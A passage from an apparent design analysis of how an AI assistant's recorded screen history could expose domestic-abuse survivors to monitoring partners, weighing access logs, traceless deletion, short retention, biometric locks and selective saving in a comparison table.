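A survivor usually can't tell that her partner has been reading the recorded history. A log of who searched it would address this problem, which most other safeguards don't. Slupska and Tanczer propose that a device notify its other users whenever someone checks a sensitive record, such as the times people entered the house. They expect this to discourage routine checking.

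An access log works best when each person has their own account. If a couple shares one, the log shows only that somebody opened the screen history at 2 a.m. on Wednesday, though that could still be useful to a woman who knows she was asleep then. The log could also record how the person got in. An entry marked "opened with a PIN" would stand out if she always used face recognition.

Her partner could read the log too. Turk and Hutchings found that participants used device histories and logs to monitor and manipulate people. If the log included search terms, he might learn that she had searched the history for "shelter" to check what it had recorded. The log should therefore record that someone opened the history, but not what they searched for.

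Deletion is harder to make safe. Suppose a woman deletes Tuesday evening's entry about a shelter, and the log records every change. Her partner can no longer see the shelter's name but can see that someone deleted half an hour from that evening, which gives the partner a reason to question her.

If the log doesn't record deletions, an abuser could write to his partner's friend in her name, delete the snapshots and insist that she sent the message herself. ETSI lists deleting evidence among the ways abusers make people doubt their own account of events. Slupska and Tanczer think nobody should be able to change a smart lock's access log, partly so that a survivor can prove that someone broke a court order.

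They also recommend keeping sign-in records vague enough that an abuser who sees them can't use them to endanger someone. However, an entry such as "Opened on Tuesday", which would reveal little about a victim's movements, wouldn't help her prove that her abuser opened the history while she was at work.

For a screen history, logging views but not deletions seems the better compromise. It would let a survivor notice that her partner was reading the history, and remove something dangerous without alerting him. However, he could also erase evidence without her knowing. She can reduce that risk by having an advocate copy important entries, but she can't undo the violence that might follow if he learns what she deleted. This is a judgement about which harm is worse, and some survivors who need evidence might disagree.

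A gap in the timeline can reveal a deletion to a partner even if the log doesn't record it. To avoid gaps, Computer History could replace its ten-minute entries with one daily summary and rewrite that summary after the user deletes something. The assistant shouldn't fill gaps with invented activity, because false entries could mislead the user or a court.

Deleting an entry without leaving a trace would help a monitored woman only if she did it before her partner read the entry. The main drawback for other users is that they couldn't tell whether someone had removed part of their own history.

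### Safeguards against each route

The table compares the safeguards with the five ways a partner could access the record, assuming that the company builds each safeguard well and that the partner can't turn it off.

| Safeguard | Finds the computer unlocked | Knows the password or PIN | Makes her keep it on and show him | Sets up the computer first | Shares her AI account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
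| Recording indicator | No effect | No effect | No effect | May alert her | No effect |
| Repeated reminders | No effect | No effect | No effect | May alert her | May warn her about copies |
| Face or fingerprint with no PIN fallback | Blocks him | Blocks him unless he is registered | No effect | Blocks him unless he is registered | No effect on copies in chats |
| Short retention | Limits what he finds | Limits what he finds | Little effect if he checks often | Limits what he finds | Helps only if copies expire too |
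| Exclusion of help-seeking pages | Hides the pages it recognises | Hides the pages it recognises | Hides the pages it recognises | Hides the pages it recognises | Hides the pages it recognises |
| Deletion with no visible gap | Helps if she deletes in time | Helps if she deletes in time | Helps if she deletes in time | Helps if she knows about the record | Helps only if it removes copies |
| Log of who opened the history | May alert her afterwards | May alert her afterwards | No effect, since she already knows | May alert her afterwards | Helps only if it covers other devices |
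| No remote or shared-account access | No effect | Blocks him from a distance | No effect | Blocks him from a distance | Blocks him |
| Saving only what she selects | Leaves little to find | Leaves little to find | Helps unless he makes her save more | Leaves little to find | Leaves little to find |

Sign-in checks and warnings do nothing when an abusive partner makes the user open the history herself. She is safer only if the entry that would endanger her is missing and its absence looks normal. Selective saving comes closest to this because the user chooses what to save, so a history with nothing from a given evening is ordinary. If the assistant recorded automatically, she would have to explain the gap.
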